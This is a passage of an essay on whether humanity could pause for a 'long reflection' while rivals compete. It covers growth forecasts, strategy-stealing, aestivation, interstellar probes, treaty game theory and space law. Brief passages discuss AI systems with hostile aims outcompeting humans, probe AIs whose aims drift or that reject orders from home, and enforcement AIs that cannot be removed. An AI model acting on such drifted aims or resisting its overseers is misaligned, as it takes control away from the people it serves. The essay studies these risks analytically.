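Davidson also considered whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's mental labour. It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a competitor caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, far too much for any company to buy. But a company might acquire $1 trillion of equipment that could build copies of itself. If this equipment doubled every month for nine months, the company would have $512 trillion of it.

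Davidson thinks this is plausible but unlikely. He estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double when AI first became able to do all human work. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided that the company's chances were better than this suggests, because the race would begin after a burst of progress in AI software, when the company would have far more capable systems to design its robots. A company can also coordinate more easily than a country can, and could turn down any sale that would help its competitors. But the government would have strong national security reasons to intervene.

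A pause by the competitors could decide the outcome. If the equipment doubled every two months, the company would have only about $23 trillion when the others caught up after nine months. If the others paused for nine months first and then took nine months to catch up, the company would have $512 trillion.

### Doubts about explosive growth

Most economists expect AI to raise growth far less than this view assumes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5 percent a year, somewhat faster than the 2 percent or so in most official forecasts. The economists also made forecasts for a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all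 industrial tasks faster than people. Even then, the median forecast for 2050 was growth of 3.5 percent a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure would lie between 1 and 7 percent. The survey predates the latest advances in AI, but that matters little for the 3.5 percent forecast, which already assumes rapid progress.

Economists explained their forecasts by pointing out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants and data centres take years to build, the population is ageing, and no developed economy has sustained growth of 10 percent or more.

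Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, express the main doubt mathematically. They treat production as a set of essential tasks, so the slowest tasks, or "weak links", limit total output. If machines take over a share s of the economy and become infinitely productive at it, total output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Here σ, which they set at 0.3, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI did all mental work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18 percent, because the remaining tasks would still need as much labour and equipment as before. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of a weak link. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

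Jones and Tonetti then simulate how automation might spread. If machines keep improving at the rate seen in American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Income never becomes infinite if some essential tasks always require people. If people kept 5 percent of tasks and the rest were infinitely automated, output would be about 3.6 times higher at their value of σ. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

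Other economists' models produce much faster growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy in which advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research, with 5 percent automation elsewhere, led to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the research on AI and growth, conclude that machines able to make more machines would dramatically raise growth by themselves, while automating research alone might not.

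The models differ less than their forecasts do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines can do every task, so the dispute is largely about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Past automation is a good guide to this if AI remains one tool among many, but a poor one if AI can design a robot for each remaining task.

A country that paused alone would lose much more of its share under some of these forecasts than under others. The next table shows the share it would keep if it started out equal to its rival and then stopped growing while the rival grew at a constant rate.

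| Rival's growth per year | 1-year halt | 10-year halt | 100-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 49% | 44% | 8% |
| 3.5% | 49% | 41% | 3% |
| 7% | 48% | 34% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 43% | 7% | almost nothing |
| 100% | 33% | 0.1% | almost nothing |

If the economists are right, a country could pause for a few years and remain a major power. But no country could pause alone for the centuries Ord had in mind and remain one, even if AI hardly changed the growth rate.

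### Catching up after the pause

These figures are based on the assumption that the paused country learns nothing from its rival, which is too pessimistic. When it resumes, it can copy whatever the rival has published, sold or failed to keep secret. It can also skip the rival's failed experiments and so pass through the same stages faster. For now, it could resume with fairly recent AI, since the best downloadable models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

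Countries that fall behind can catch up, but they don't always. Income per person in Mali was perhaps a fifth of Britain's in 1800, and it is about a twenty-fifth today. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, note that economists in the 1990s found little evidence that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones since the 1960s, but they find that poor countries have been catching up since 2000, partly because rich countries have grown more slowly. Poor countries often lack the reliable electricity, capital and experienced managers that new technology requires. A rich country that chose to pause would still have all of these, so its prospects would be more like post-war Japan's than Mali's.

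A ceiling on growth would let a country that paused catch up even if it copied nothing. In the superexponential example, suppose technology reaches its limits when an economy is 200 times its original size. The leader reaches that size in year 19.9, when it is about 51 times larger than the country that paused. The other country is extremely weak by comparison until it reaches the same size five years later, and from then on the two are equal.

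This recovery depends on what the leader does in the meantime. It might use those five years to conquer its rival, or to take resources in space that the rival would need to grow as large. Once technology can improve no further, the size of an economy depends on how much matter and energy it has.

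## The view that resources can be claimed now and their use decided later

A country that wants to reflect but fears falling behind could keep competing while it thinks. It would grow, build and claim matter in space as fast as its rivals, but would commit none of its resources to a final purpose until it had finished reflecting. If that were possible, the delay would put it at almost no disadvantage relative to its rivals.

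The plan depends on separating the pursuit of power from its use. The essay *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* attributes this idea to Paul Christiano and describes two phases, one for maximising influence and one for fulfilling values. Almost any goal requires energy, matter and computing power, so parties with very different values might behave alike in the first phase. A party that did not yet know its values could do the same.

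### Copying whatever works

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, asks whether people could compete successfully with AI systems with hostile aims. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain the group about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. The name comes from game theory, where some proofs show that a player cannot be at a disadvantage because that player could adopt any winning strategy the opponent had.

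Suppose a party that knows what it wants controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and undecided parties control the other 99 percent. The undecided could divide into 99 groups, each controlling 1 percent, and copy the first party's methods. The hundred competitors would then differ only in what they eventually did with their winnings. By symmetry, each could expect 1 percent of the total winnings, so the undecided would keep their 99 percent.

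In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Carlsmith (2025) illustrates this with a utilitarian who competes against a machine that wants only to make paperclips. The two do the same things until the end, when one makes paperclips and the other makes happy minds. In the discussion below the post, Christiano suggests that an undecided person might tell an AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than to start a car company.

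Christiano offered this as a premise, thinking it worthwhile to study how it could fail, and he listed many ways. The main one is that nobody may know how to make powerful AI pursue its owner's aims. A reckless rival could then use systems that a careful party could not safely copy. Humans are also easier to kill than machines, so a hostile AI could make threats that its opponents could not return. People who care less about the distant future than their rivals do will also put less effort into gaining influence over it. Christiano thinks this gives the rivals a one-time advantage but leaves the competition otherwise unchanged.

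Wei Dai replied that a one-time advantage could still deprive people of much of the universe's potential value, especially if reflection would have convinced them to care more about the long run. This is a serious problem for claiming resources now and deciding their use later, because a party must choose how hard to compete before it has worked out what it wants the resources for. By the time it learns that it should have claimed more, others may own the rest.

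Carlsmith adds further exceptions. Some parties will not lie or steal to win, and some will not use a strategy that causes great suffering. A party that never asks whether its strategy causes suffering can go ahead with it, even if it would be horrified on reflection. The hardest case is a competitor that Carlsmith calls a locust, which values growth for its own sake and so has no later use to save resources for. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A party that hoped to use the galaxy later could keep up only by burning it too. How often it would face this choice depends on how much faster a party can expand by burning more.

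### Reflecting on the way

Andrew Kao, who researches political economy and AI, has suggested on the EA Forum that space settlers could hold the long reflection during their voyage, which might last thousands, millions or even billions of years. They could restructure their society as they saw fit along the way. Reflection would not delay their arrival, since they would have to travel anyway. If they concluded that settling space was wrong, they could turn back or, in the worst case, destroy themselves.

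The travellers would have less time than this suggests if their ships were very fast. At 99 percent of light speed, clocks on board run about seven times slower than clocks at home, so a crossing of 1,000 light years would last only about 140 years for the passengers. Turning back would also take much more fuel. If a rocket burns nine-tenths of its mass each time it speeds up or slows down, it must weigh 100 tonnes at departure to deliver one tonne to another star, and 10,000 tonnes to be able to stop halfway, fly home and stop again with the same payload.

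The travellers might not judge the voyage fairly either. Stocker asked whether the philosophers of a long reflection would blindly defend their own society, as Aristotle defended his. People on a starship whose descendants can survive only by reaching its destination have a strong reason to approve of settlement. Even if one ship turned back, it would leave its destination open to anyone who had reflected less.

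### Saving matter for a colder universe

A civilisation might gain from leaving its resources unused for a very long time. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, used this idea to explain why astronomers see no aliens. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, is that older civilisations have already claimed the matter they want and are waiting for the universe to cool.

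The reasoning starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer must give off to erase one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, so halving the temperature doubles the number of bits the same energy can erase. A computer can in principle avoid most erasures, but correcting errors still requires some. Space is now at about 3 kelvin. In about 1.4 trillion years it will settle at roughly 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, and a unit of energy will then be enough for about 10^30 times as many erasures as today. The mass of the Earth could then power more computation than the observable universe could now.

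Because the expansion of space carries other galaxies away, a civilisation that believed this would claim resources early and wait to use them. It would have far longer to reflect than the million years MacAskill once mentioned, and it would be better off for having waited.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found an error in the physics. The hypothesis assumes that computers must release their waste heat into the cold background of space, but they don't need to while there are hot and cold bodies within reach. A heat engine running between two such bodies can power a computer to erase bits until their temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far out of balance the bodies were at the start, not on the temperature of space. Until a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can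 reach and used up every such imbalance, it therefore has no reason to wait.

This correction removes the reward for waiting but adds no penalty, because matter that a civilisation can keep from running down will support as much computation later as it would today. The incentive to claim resources remains. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of space gives a civilisation an extra reason to take as much of the universe as it can, including inert matter that would otherwise be useless. It is therefore physically possible to claim resources now and use them later, but the delay brings no gain in computation.

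### Colonies too far away to consult

The plan requires whoever finishes the reflection to tell the colonies what to do. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how much the parts of such a civilization could communicate before the expansion of space cut them off from each other.

Like Ord, Olson starts from the farthest distance that light leaving today can ever travel, and puts it at 16.6 billion light years. In the time a ship takes to travel a distance R at a fraction v of light speed, light would travel R/v. Each message between the colony and home adds another R, and the total can't exceed the limit. The farthest colony that can exchange n messages with home is therefore at the distance R where R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light years. The first message is the colony's report that it exists, and the second is the reply.

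The whole civilisation eventually reaches a distance of v × 16.6 billion light years. Olson divides the radius of the region that can exchange at least n messages with home by this distance, then cubes the result to get that region's share of the civilisation's final volume, 1/(1 + vn)^3.

| Speed of expansion | Can report home | Can also get a reply | Can exchange ten messages |
|---|---|---|---|
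| 20% of light speed | 58% | 36% | 4% |
| 50% of light speed | 30% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| close to light speed | 12.5% | 4% | less than 0.1% |

With the fastest ships, seven-eighths of the civilisation could never send a message home. The share that can communicate with home is higher for slower ships only because they settle much less. At 20 percent of light speed, the region that can get a reply is about one-thirteenth as large as it would be at close to light speed.

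Our own group of galaxies will stay together, so colonies within it could exchange messages indefinitely. The nearest large galaxy outside the group, NGC 300, is about six million light years away. Colonists there could exchange at most about 2,770 messages with home, and each would take at least six million years to arrive. Even inside the Milky Way, a colony would have to be within 5,000 light years of home to ask a question and get an answer during a 10,000-year reflection.

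These limits apply to conversation, but a colony awaiting instructions needs only a one-way message, so people at home can instruct colonies they will never be able to question or inspect. Suppose probes leave at half the speed of light, and people at home reflect for 10,000 years before broadcasting their conclusion. The broadcast overtakes the probes 10,000 light years out, so a probe bound for any star beyond that distance will receive its instructions before it arrives. People at home could also take much longer to decide. If the probes travelled at 90 percent of light speed, a message sent a billion years after them could still reach every place they would ever settle.

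### A probe with orders to wait

Waiting is hardest when a probe arrives before the decision about how to use the resources reaches it. MacAskill describes a suitable probe in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). It would carry a highly capable AI and tiny general-purpose robots, and on arrival it would build an industrial base, including a radio telescope array to receive further instructions.

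Suppose its makers send such a probe to a star 1,000 light years away at half the speed of light. It arrives in year 2,000. Home finishes reflecting in year 10,000, and the decision arrives in year 11,000, so the probe has to hold the system for 9,000 years. If it meets something unexpected on its first day, it cannot get advice before year 4,000. Its makers would have to give it at least the following before launch:

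- The limits of the claim, such as whether it includes every planet and comet, and what to do if someone else is already there.
- An allowance of matter and energy for telescopes, repairs and defence, and a rule on whether the probe may build further probes.
- Rules on force that say what counts as an intrusion, and when to bargain, fight or give way.
- A list of things it must not disturb, which might include native microbes or a planet that could one day support life.
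- A way to recognise a genuine order, and a rule for choosing between two governments at home that both claim the right to give one.
- A default for the case in which no order ever comes.

Several of these are the kind of moral question the reflection was supposed to settle. The default may matter most, because if home destroys itself in year 5,000, whatever its engineers wrote as a precaution becomes the final purpose of every system it has claimed.

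Sandberg and colleagues considered what a civilisation should do if it had to fix its plans early and could not renegotiate them after its ships left. They suggest hedging, so that colonies could still carry out other theories of value if the favoured one turned out to be wrong. For example, a probe might have orders to leave every planet whole, since a colony could take a planet apart later but could not easily put it back together. The probe would then have less to build with than a rival that takes planets apart at once.

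### Whether the caretakers would stay loyal

A probe can guard against simple copying errors by storing many copies of its instructions and comparing them. But an AI that can run an industry and negotiate with strangers has to learn, and its aims may change as it learns. MacAskill suggests keeping copies of the original AI in several places and reloading it from time to time to check whether its successors still share its aims.

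If this worked, it would preserve a bad instruction as faithfully as a good one. It would also make home a tempting target for a coup during the reflection. Probes that obey any properly authorised order will obey whoever seizes the power to authorise it, so a coup could capture every claim at once. Probes built to judge orders for themselves might resist a usurper, but they might also reject the true conclusion of the reflection, which could well seem strange to machines built before it began.

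Precautions like these take effort, and Carlsmith points out that a rival that does not care what its successors value can skip them. Olson notes that expansion would continue even if values drifted, as long as each colony had some reason of its own to settle the next galaxy. A party that claims resources now and decides their use later, however, needs every generation of its machines to remain willing to give up what they hold, and machines that stopped being willing might spread just as well.

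### What it takes to hold on

Sandberg and colleagues expect a dormant civilisation to leave machines to guard its claims against invaders and against any of its own members who try to use the resources early. They think the defenders would often have the advantage, because defenders can build up large stockpiles on site while attackers must carry everything across enormous distances. But attackers could draw on a wider area as word spread, and the forces arriving at any one point could grow with the square of the time.

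A defender could also threaten to destroy its own resources, so that an invader would gain nothing by attacking. This might deter an invader who wanted the resources, but not one who only wanted to keep the defender from using them. And if the defender carried out the threat, it would destroy the resources it was trying to save.

The claim that defence has the advantage in space is a guess, and Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people are about it. A commenter on the published version of his talk put the chance at about 80 percent, but conceded that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they cannot dodge. If the commenter is right about this, a party that leaves its matter as planets and asteroids might have less to defend than one that has already built on it.

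Guarding claimed resources at a steady rate would use up too little to matter during a reflection of ordinary length. If guards and repairs used up a millionth of a star system's remaining resources every million years, 10,000 years of reflection would use up one part in a hundred million. Over the 1.4 trillion years of the aestivation hypothesis, the same rate would use up about three-quarters of the system's resources.

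An arms race would consume far more resources, since each side has to match what the other uses. If a rival turned half of its star systems into weapons, a party that meant to leave its own untouched might have to do the same, and would lose half of them before deciding what to use them for. Competition in growth has a similar effect, since fuel burned to reach the next star can't be recovered. The strategy-stealing assumption implies only that the undecided can keep their share of what remains, and very little might remain.

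### Who gets the claims

This view assumes that somebody already has a right to the claims, but people might have decided otherwise after reflecting. Forethought's essay considers three ways to make the first division of the stars, a division that could be permanent if star systems are easy to defend. If whoever reaches a star system first can keep it, the groups with the most power when settlement begins will keep that power. In an auction, the richest will win. A more principled procedure could also go badly if its principles were mistaken. Owners could trade or give away star systems afterwards, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

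European governments claimed much of Africa before they had any use for it, and those claims determined who later decided how to use it. Suppose three powers claim 60, 30 and 10 percent of the reachable stars, and only the smallest intends to reflect. It can apply its conclusions to only a tenth of the stars unless it persuades the other two or has something to trade. If all three reflect, the largest has the most to lose from any theory on which the stars should belong to everyone equally.

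Stocker makes a more general form of this objection. He suggests that humanity might look back on the decisions that led to the long reflection as we now look back on the environmental damage of the Industrial Revolution. He thinks people may be able to repair such damage, but that changes to human nature and some political changes might be impossible to undo. Claims that nobody can take back would raise the same problem. A party could surrender its own claims if it later decided they were a mistake, but it could not make its rivals surrender theirs.

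## The view that rivals should agree on rules before the race begins

A country that pauses alone falls behind only because its rivals carry on, so an agreement that binds them too removes most of what it would lose by pausing. The remaining loss comes from the delay itself, and by Ord's figures it is tiny even for a wait of 10,000 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want countries to agree on rules for space before anyone can race for it, and if possible before anyone knows who would win.

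### When a promise to wait is worth keeping

Suppose two powers can each race to claim the unowned resources of space or wait until they have reflected. The resources are worth 100 points. If both wait, they later divide the resources peacefully and get 50 each. If both race, they waste 40 points between them on weapons and haste and get 30 each. The table shows two versions of the game, which differ only in what happens when one power races and the other waits.

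| What the powers do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 each | 50 each |
| One races, one waits | 70 for the racer, 10 for the other | 40 for the racer, 25 for the other |
| Both race | 30 each | 30 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each power does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings a payoff of 70 rather than 50 if the other waits, and 30 rather than 10 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 30, although each would have got 50 if both had waited. A promise to wait doesn't change this, because each would gain by breaking it.

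In the assurance game, a power that expects the other to wait should wait too, since waiting then yields 50 and racing yields 40. It should race only if it expects the other to race. Mutual waiting and mutual racing are both stable, and the powers need only enough confidence in each other to reach mutual waiting, the better outcome.

Early detection can turn the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. Suppose a power has a 75 percent chance of noticing its rival's race in time to join in, so that both get 30. A cheat can then expect a quarter of 70 plus three-quarters of 30, which is 40, and the other power 25. With these payoffs, cheating stops being profitable once the chance of detection exceeds one half. Better detection also reduces the trust required. At a 60 percent chance of detection, a power should wait only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to wait. At 75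 percent, that threshold falls to one-third.

The powers' values can have the same effect. If a power thought that reflection would make its half of the resources one and a half times as valuable, it would value joint waiting at 75 points and prefer it to winning a race alone. But this works only if racing would spoil the reflection, because a power that could claim resources now and reflect later would expect the same improvement on its 70 points.

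Repetition also helps. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that the United States could pledge to build only a certain amount of new power generation each year, and that China might then do the same. Either country could respond to cheating in one year by expanding in the next. If the prisoner's dilemma in the table were played every year, a country that cheated would gain 20 points once and lose 20 in every later year. Waiting would be the better choice as long as each round had a better than even chance of being followed by another. This reasoning applies to power stations but not to any step that ends the game, such as launching probes that nobody can overtake.

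### Bargaining before the winner is known

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that the United States and China agree now that whichever country wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that both countries should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of all power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. The average share is the same, so the preference depends on additional power and resources being worth less to a country the more it already has.

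Suppose the value of resources to a rival grows with their square root, so that four times as much is worth twice as much. A rival with probability p of winning everything will then accept any guaranteed share above p². If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning and the laggard 20 percent, the leader needs at least 64 percent of the resources and the laggard at least 4 percent. They can bargain over the other 32 percent.

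If one side has probability p of winning, the share left to bargain over is 2p(1 − p). That is half of the total when the two sides are evenly matched, 2 percent when one is 99 percent sure to win, and nothing when the winner is certain. A deal that both would sign today may therefore be impossible a few years later, even if neither side has changed its aims.

This kind of bargain benefits people less if their wants have no limit. Someone who wants as many happy minds as possible may value the last galaxy as highly as the first, and so be indifferent between a guaranteed fifth of the galaxies and a one-in-five chance of getting them all. Such a person still has reason to avoid a wasteful race, but gains nothing from being guaranteed a share.

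### Temporary rules and triggers

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not propose a single treaty for everything above the atmosphere. They suggest that rules could apply separately to three regions:

- In orbit, countries could limit how many objects they launch.
- In the rest of the solar system, they could ban certain uses of resources, or require United Nations approval before anyone claims or uses them.
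- Beyond the solar system, they could allow missions only with a high degree of international consensus.

Governments may find it easiest to agree on rules for other star systems, because hardly anyone has plans for them, whereas mining companies already have an interest in the rules for asteroids. *Space governance*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that any one country is less likely than humanity to survive into the distant future. Governments therefore have less reason to fight over very distant gains, and might give way on them to show goodwill. The guide concedes that it is not obvious that governments behave this way in practice.

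An "if-then" agreement takes effect only if a stated event occurs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest two such triggers: the start of an intelligence explosion, and the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's. They would define the start of the intelligence explosion in advance, for example as the point when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. A government that thinks the trigger event will never happen can sign without expecting to give anything up.

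The trigger needs careful wording. If its definition counted satellite internet and television, ordinary business might set off rules meant for the industrialisation of the solar system. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion, and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that it could exceed $1 trillion, nearly 1 percent of today's world output, by 2040 without any space mining.

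The trigger must also leave enough time to act. If the space economy doubled every year while Earth's stayed the same size, it would grow from 1 percent to equality in less than seven years. If it doubled every month, this would take less than seven months. Governments would need to write the rules and set up inspections before the trigger, because they would have little time for either afterwards.

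Forethought also recommends agreements that expire unless their members renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, since the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill suggests that the period could be 20 years, for example, or the time it takes to do a set amount of computation. His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Talks on permanent terms began after five years, and those terms came into force four years later.

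MacAskill estimates that an agreement to leave space resources unclaimed would lower the limit on industrial growth about a billionfold, because the Sun gives off so much more energy than the Earth receives. Such an agreement could therefore slow the race greatly, but a country could also gain a great deal by breaking it.

### Dividing space in advance

Rivals could also agree on who will own what, and leave the resources untouched until they have finished reflecting. Neither side would then gain territory by arriving first. The two powers in the table could agree on 50 points each, and a less evenly matched pair might settle on 80 and 20. Forethought mentions a "grand bargain" in which the division is between value systems rather than countries.

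International rules on orbits and radio frequencies offer a modest precedent. They treat both as resources to be used equitably, and for some frequency bands they reserve an orbital position for every member country, including those with no satellites. A submission from the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, suggests these rules as a model for the Moon.

Dividing the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies equally among eight billion people, rather than among states, would give everyone two or three. But MacAskill asks whether future generations and digital people should also have shares, and what to do about people who do not care about owning distant stars. If every digital person received a share, whoever could copy such people fastest would get most of the universe, but without shares, digital people might own nothing in a civilisation made up almost entirely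 of beings like them. He has no answers, but he thinks the likely default, which he calls "seizers keepers", could lose almost all potential value.

80,000 Hours warns that few would bother to reach resources if they had to share everything they found, and prefers clear rules for very large windfalls. For example, a company might keep its first trillion dollars of profit from an asteroid belt and pay half of the rest into a common fund. The company would still have a reason to mine the belt, but it would also still have a reason to get there before its rivals.

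### What the law allows now

The Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, forbids countries to appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use and occupation. On its face, this covers even distant stars. The treaty is unclear on whether someone who extracts material from the Moon may own it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 set stricter rules on natural resources, but the leading space powers did not join it.

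In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens and companies own the resources they extract in space but disclaims American sovereignty over celestial bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed laws of their own. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the water.

The comparison is weaker when a company can take a whole asteroid. *Resource extraction in outer space*, a legal study, discusses a 2023 NASA contract with TransAstra for an inflatable device that could enclose an object in space. It relates this to the right of capture, a rule on Earth that gives ownership of a resource to whoever captures it. A company that enclosed a small asteroid and processed all of it might own all the material without ever owning the asteroid as territory. For small asteroids, the American approach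 comes close to giving ownership to whoever takes possession first.

The Artemis Accords extend this approach through diplomacy. The United States and seven other countries established these non-binding principles for space exploration in 2020, and their signatories hold that resource extraction can comply with the Outer Space Treaty. The Accords had 63 signatories by April 2026, according to a NASA notice reproduced in El Dispensador's *Principles for a Safe, Peaceful, and Prosperous Future in Space* (2026). China and Russia have their own lunar programme with separate rules, so the two most likely rivals in a race are not in the same system.

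Both camps take part in the United Nations committee on outer space, where a working group has been drafting principles for space resources. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), by the group's chair and vice-chair, repeated the ban on national appropriation. A separate part, for text on which the members had no common understanding, contained a clause stating that extraction does not inherently break the ban. That October, Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) still listed the clause as unsettled.

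The July draft also left open whether to create a body to monitor compliance and how to share benefits with countries that have no space industry. Its definition of space resources included bracketed text, not yet agreed, that would exclude solar energy. With that exclusion, the principles would cover mining metal for a Dyson swarm (a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun) but not capturing the sunlight, which would make the swarm's owner a billion times richer in energy.

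In April 2026 the group's chair reported a plan to circulate a consolidated draft by early September and reach consensus by 2027 (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*). The General Assembly might then adopt the principles in a resolution (UNOOSA, *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*), but they would remain recommendations. In another United Nations transcript from that session, a delegation, apparently the American one, rejected any need for further binding agreements.

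The full committee met in June and failed to agree even on a report of its own meeting. In *COPUOS at a turning point*, Martinez (2026) explains that all 110 member states must consent to every decision, and that delegations had been arguing over whether to keep the term "developing countries". The meeting also ended without an agenda for 2027 or an agreement to hold a major space summit that year. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected important new agreements on space by about 2027, which looks optimistic after the June meeting.

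### Catching a cheat and stopping one

Inspectors would find some kinds of cheating much easier to detect than others. Factories, launch sites and power stations are hard to hide and take time to build. Advances in AI software leave few visible traces, and Forethought acknowledges that a country might hope to overtake its rival before the rival found out. MacAskill thinks realistic spying would make it very hard to overtake a rival undetected. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI could inspect or negotiate over secrets, report only the result and forget the rest, so that rivals could check on each other without learning how to copy each other's weapons.

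A ban on interstellar missions would need almost perfect inspection, because one self-replicating probe could start a chain of settlements. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99 percent of light speed takes roughly as much energy as humanity now uses in eight hours. Such a launch would be conspicuous today, but an economy a thousand times larger would use that much energy in about half a minute. Inspectors would have to find the launcher before it fired, since nobody could catch the probe afterwards.

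Even if the others detect cheating, they may be too weak to stop it. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output breaks an agreement and doubles its output every year while everyone else's stays the same. It overtakes the rest of the world combined in about 19 months. If its output doubles every month, it does so in about seven weeks. In terms of the table, detection no longer helps once the waiting power cannot catch up, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

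MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that clear rules would make other countries more likely to act while they still could. A government that saw a rival seize asteroids in breach of a treaty could call for help without first having to argue about whether the seizure was wrong. Other countries would also have some leverage at the start. Forethought notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential steps in making chips, and that replacing their factories would take time.

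Advanced AI might also make promises harder to break. Two countries could build automated armies that verifiably refuse orders that would violate a treaty. They could also hand enforcement to AI systems that neither country controls, though those systems might be impossible to remove. The countries would have to install either kind of system while each could still insist on inspecting the other's, because a promise to install them after winning the race would be as hard to enforce as a promise to share.

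### Sceptical governments and unfair shares

Most governments do not seriously discuss rules for rapid expansion into space. MacAskill supposes that they consider such expansion vanishingly unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years. He expects only a few years between when they change their minds and when widespread settlement begins, which is little time to negotiate a treaty from scratch.

A clause that made travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement might at first meet little resistance in a treaty about lunar mining, because few delegates would think it mattered. But a government that signed for this reason might look for a way out once other star systems became valuable. The Outer Space Treaty's text has not changed in nearly 60 years, yet the United States adopted a law favourable to its own companies when space mining began to look commercially viable. Early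 rules may therefore keep their wording while governments reinterpret them.

Early rules might also last too long. 80,000 Hours warns that governments could lock in a worse arrangement now than they would choose later. Agreeing to divide the reachable universe before moral reflection would itself be a large and perhaps permanent decision. If the United States and China split it between them, both might consider the bargain fair, but nearly four-fifths of humanity would have no share.

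A temporary ban on claims avoids choosing the shares too soon, but a known expiry date encourages cheating. Nobody can punish cheating in the ban's last year by abandoning cooperation in the next, so each side has reason to cheat in the last year and, foreseeing this, in the year before as well. Even a country that kept its word would spend the final years building ships for the day the ban ended.

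Governments could avoid this by keeping the ban in force until they agreed on a replacement, as Intelsat's members did with their interim terms. But if the replacement needed everyone's consent, as decisions of the space committee do, one country could block settlement forever or demand an enormous share in return for its vote. A threshold of three-quarters of states, representing three-quarters of the world's people, would remove that veto, but the outvoted countries would have to accept a permanent division of the stars.

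## The view that competition should not be stopped for reflection

Hanson's greatest fear about the long reflection is something close to a permanent veto on settlement. He thinks any authority strong enough to hold humanity back for centuries would be more dangerous than the rivalry it restrained.

His 2021 post starts from the claim that irreversible change is common. Many people make similar small choices, and within a few decades these add up to deep changes that would take an enormous effort to reverse. For example, millions of people each decided to buy a car, and cities grew up around roads as a result. Delaying this change until philosophers had considered it would have required an authority to control car sales, road building and where people lived.

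Ord hoped to avoid such powers, and guessed in *The Precipice* that humanity could reach existential security with a bare minimum of binding international rules. Hanson replies that preventing a few exceptional dangers, such as nuclear war or pandemics, is a far smaller task than preventing all irreversible change for centuries, which would take a regime that deserved to be called a "world government".

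After generations of debate in a static world, many people would also come to think such a world proper or even ideal. If ending the pause took a strong consensus, a small group could keep it in place, perhaps forever. Stocker had similarly asked the year before why people who could sustain a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

Suppose 20 blocs of countries vote once a generation on whether to end the pause, all 20 must agree, and each is 90 percent likely to agree. A vote then succeeds about 12 percent of the time, so the pause lasts about eight generations on average. But if people get used to the pause and each bloc's likelihood of agreeing falls by ten percentage points every generation, the pause would probably never end, because the chance that any vote succeeds is about 13 percent.

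Hanson accepts that a pause could not last under competition, but he thinks the real danger is removing competition. Defenders of a pause, by contrast, see competition as the obstacle and want to restrain the competitors.

### A ruler without rivals

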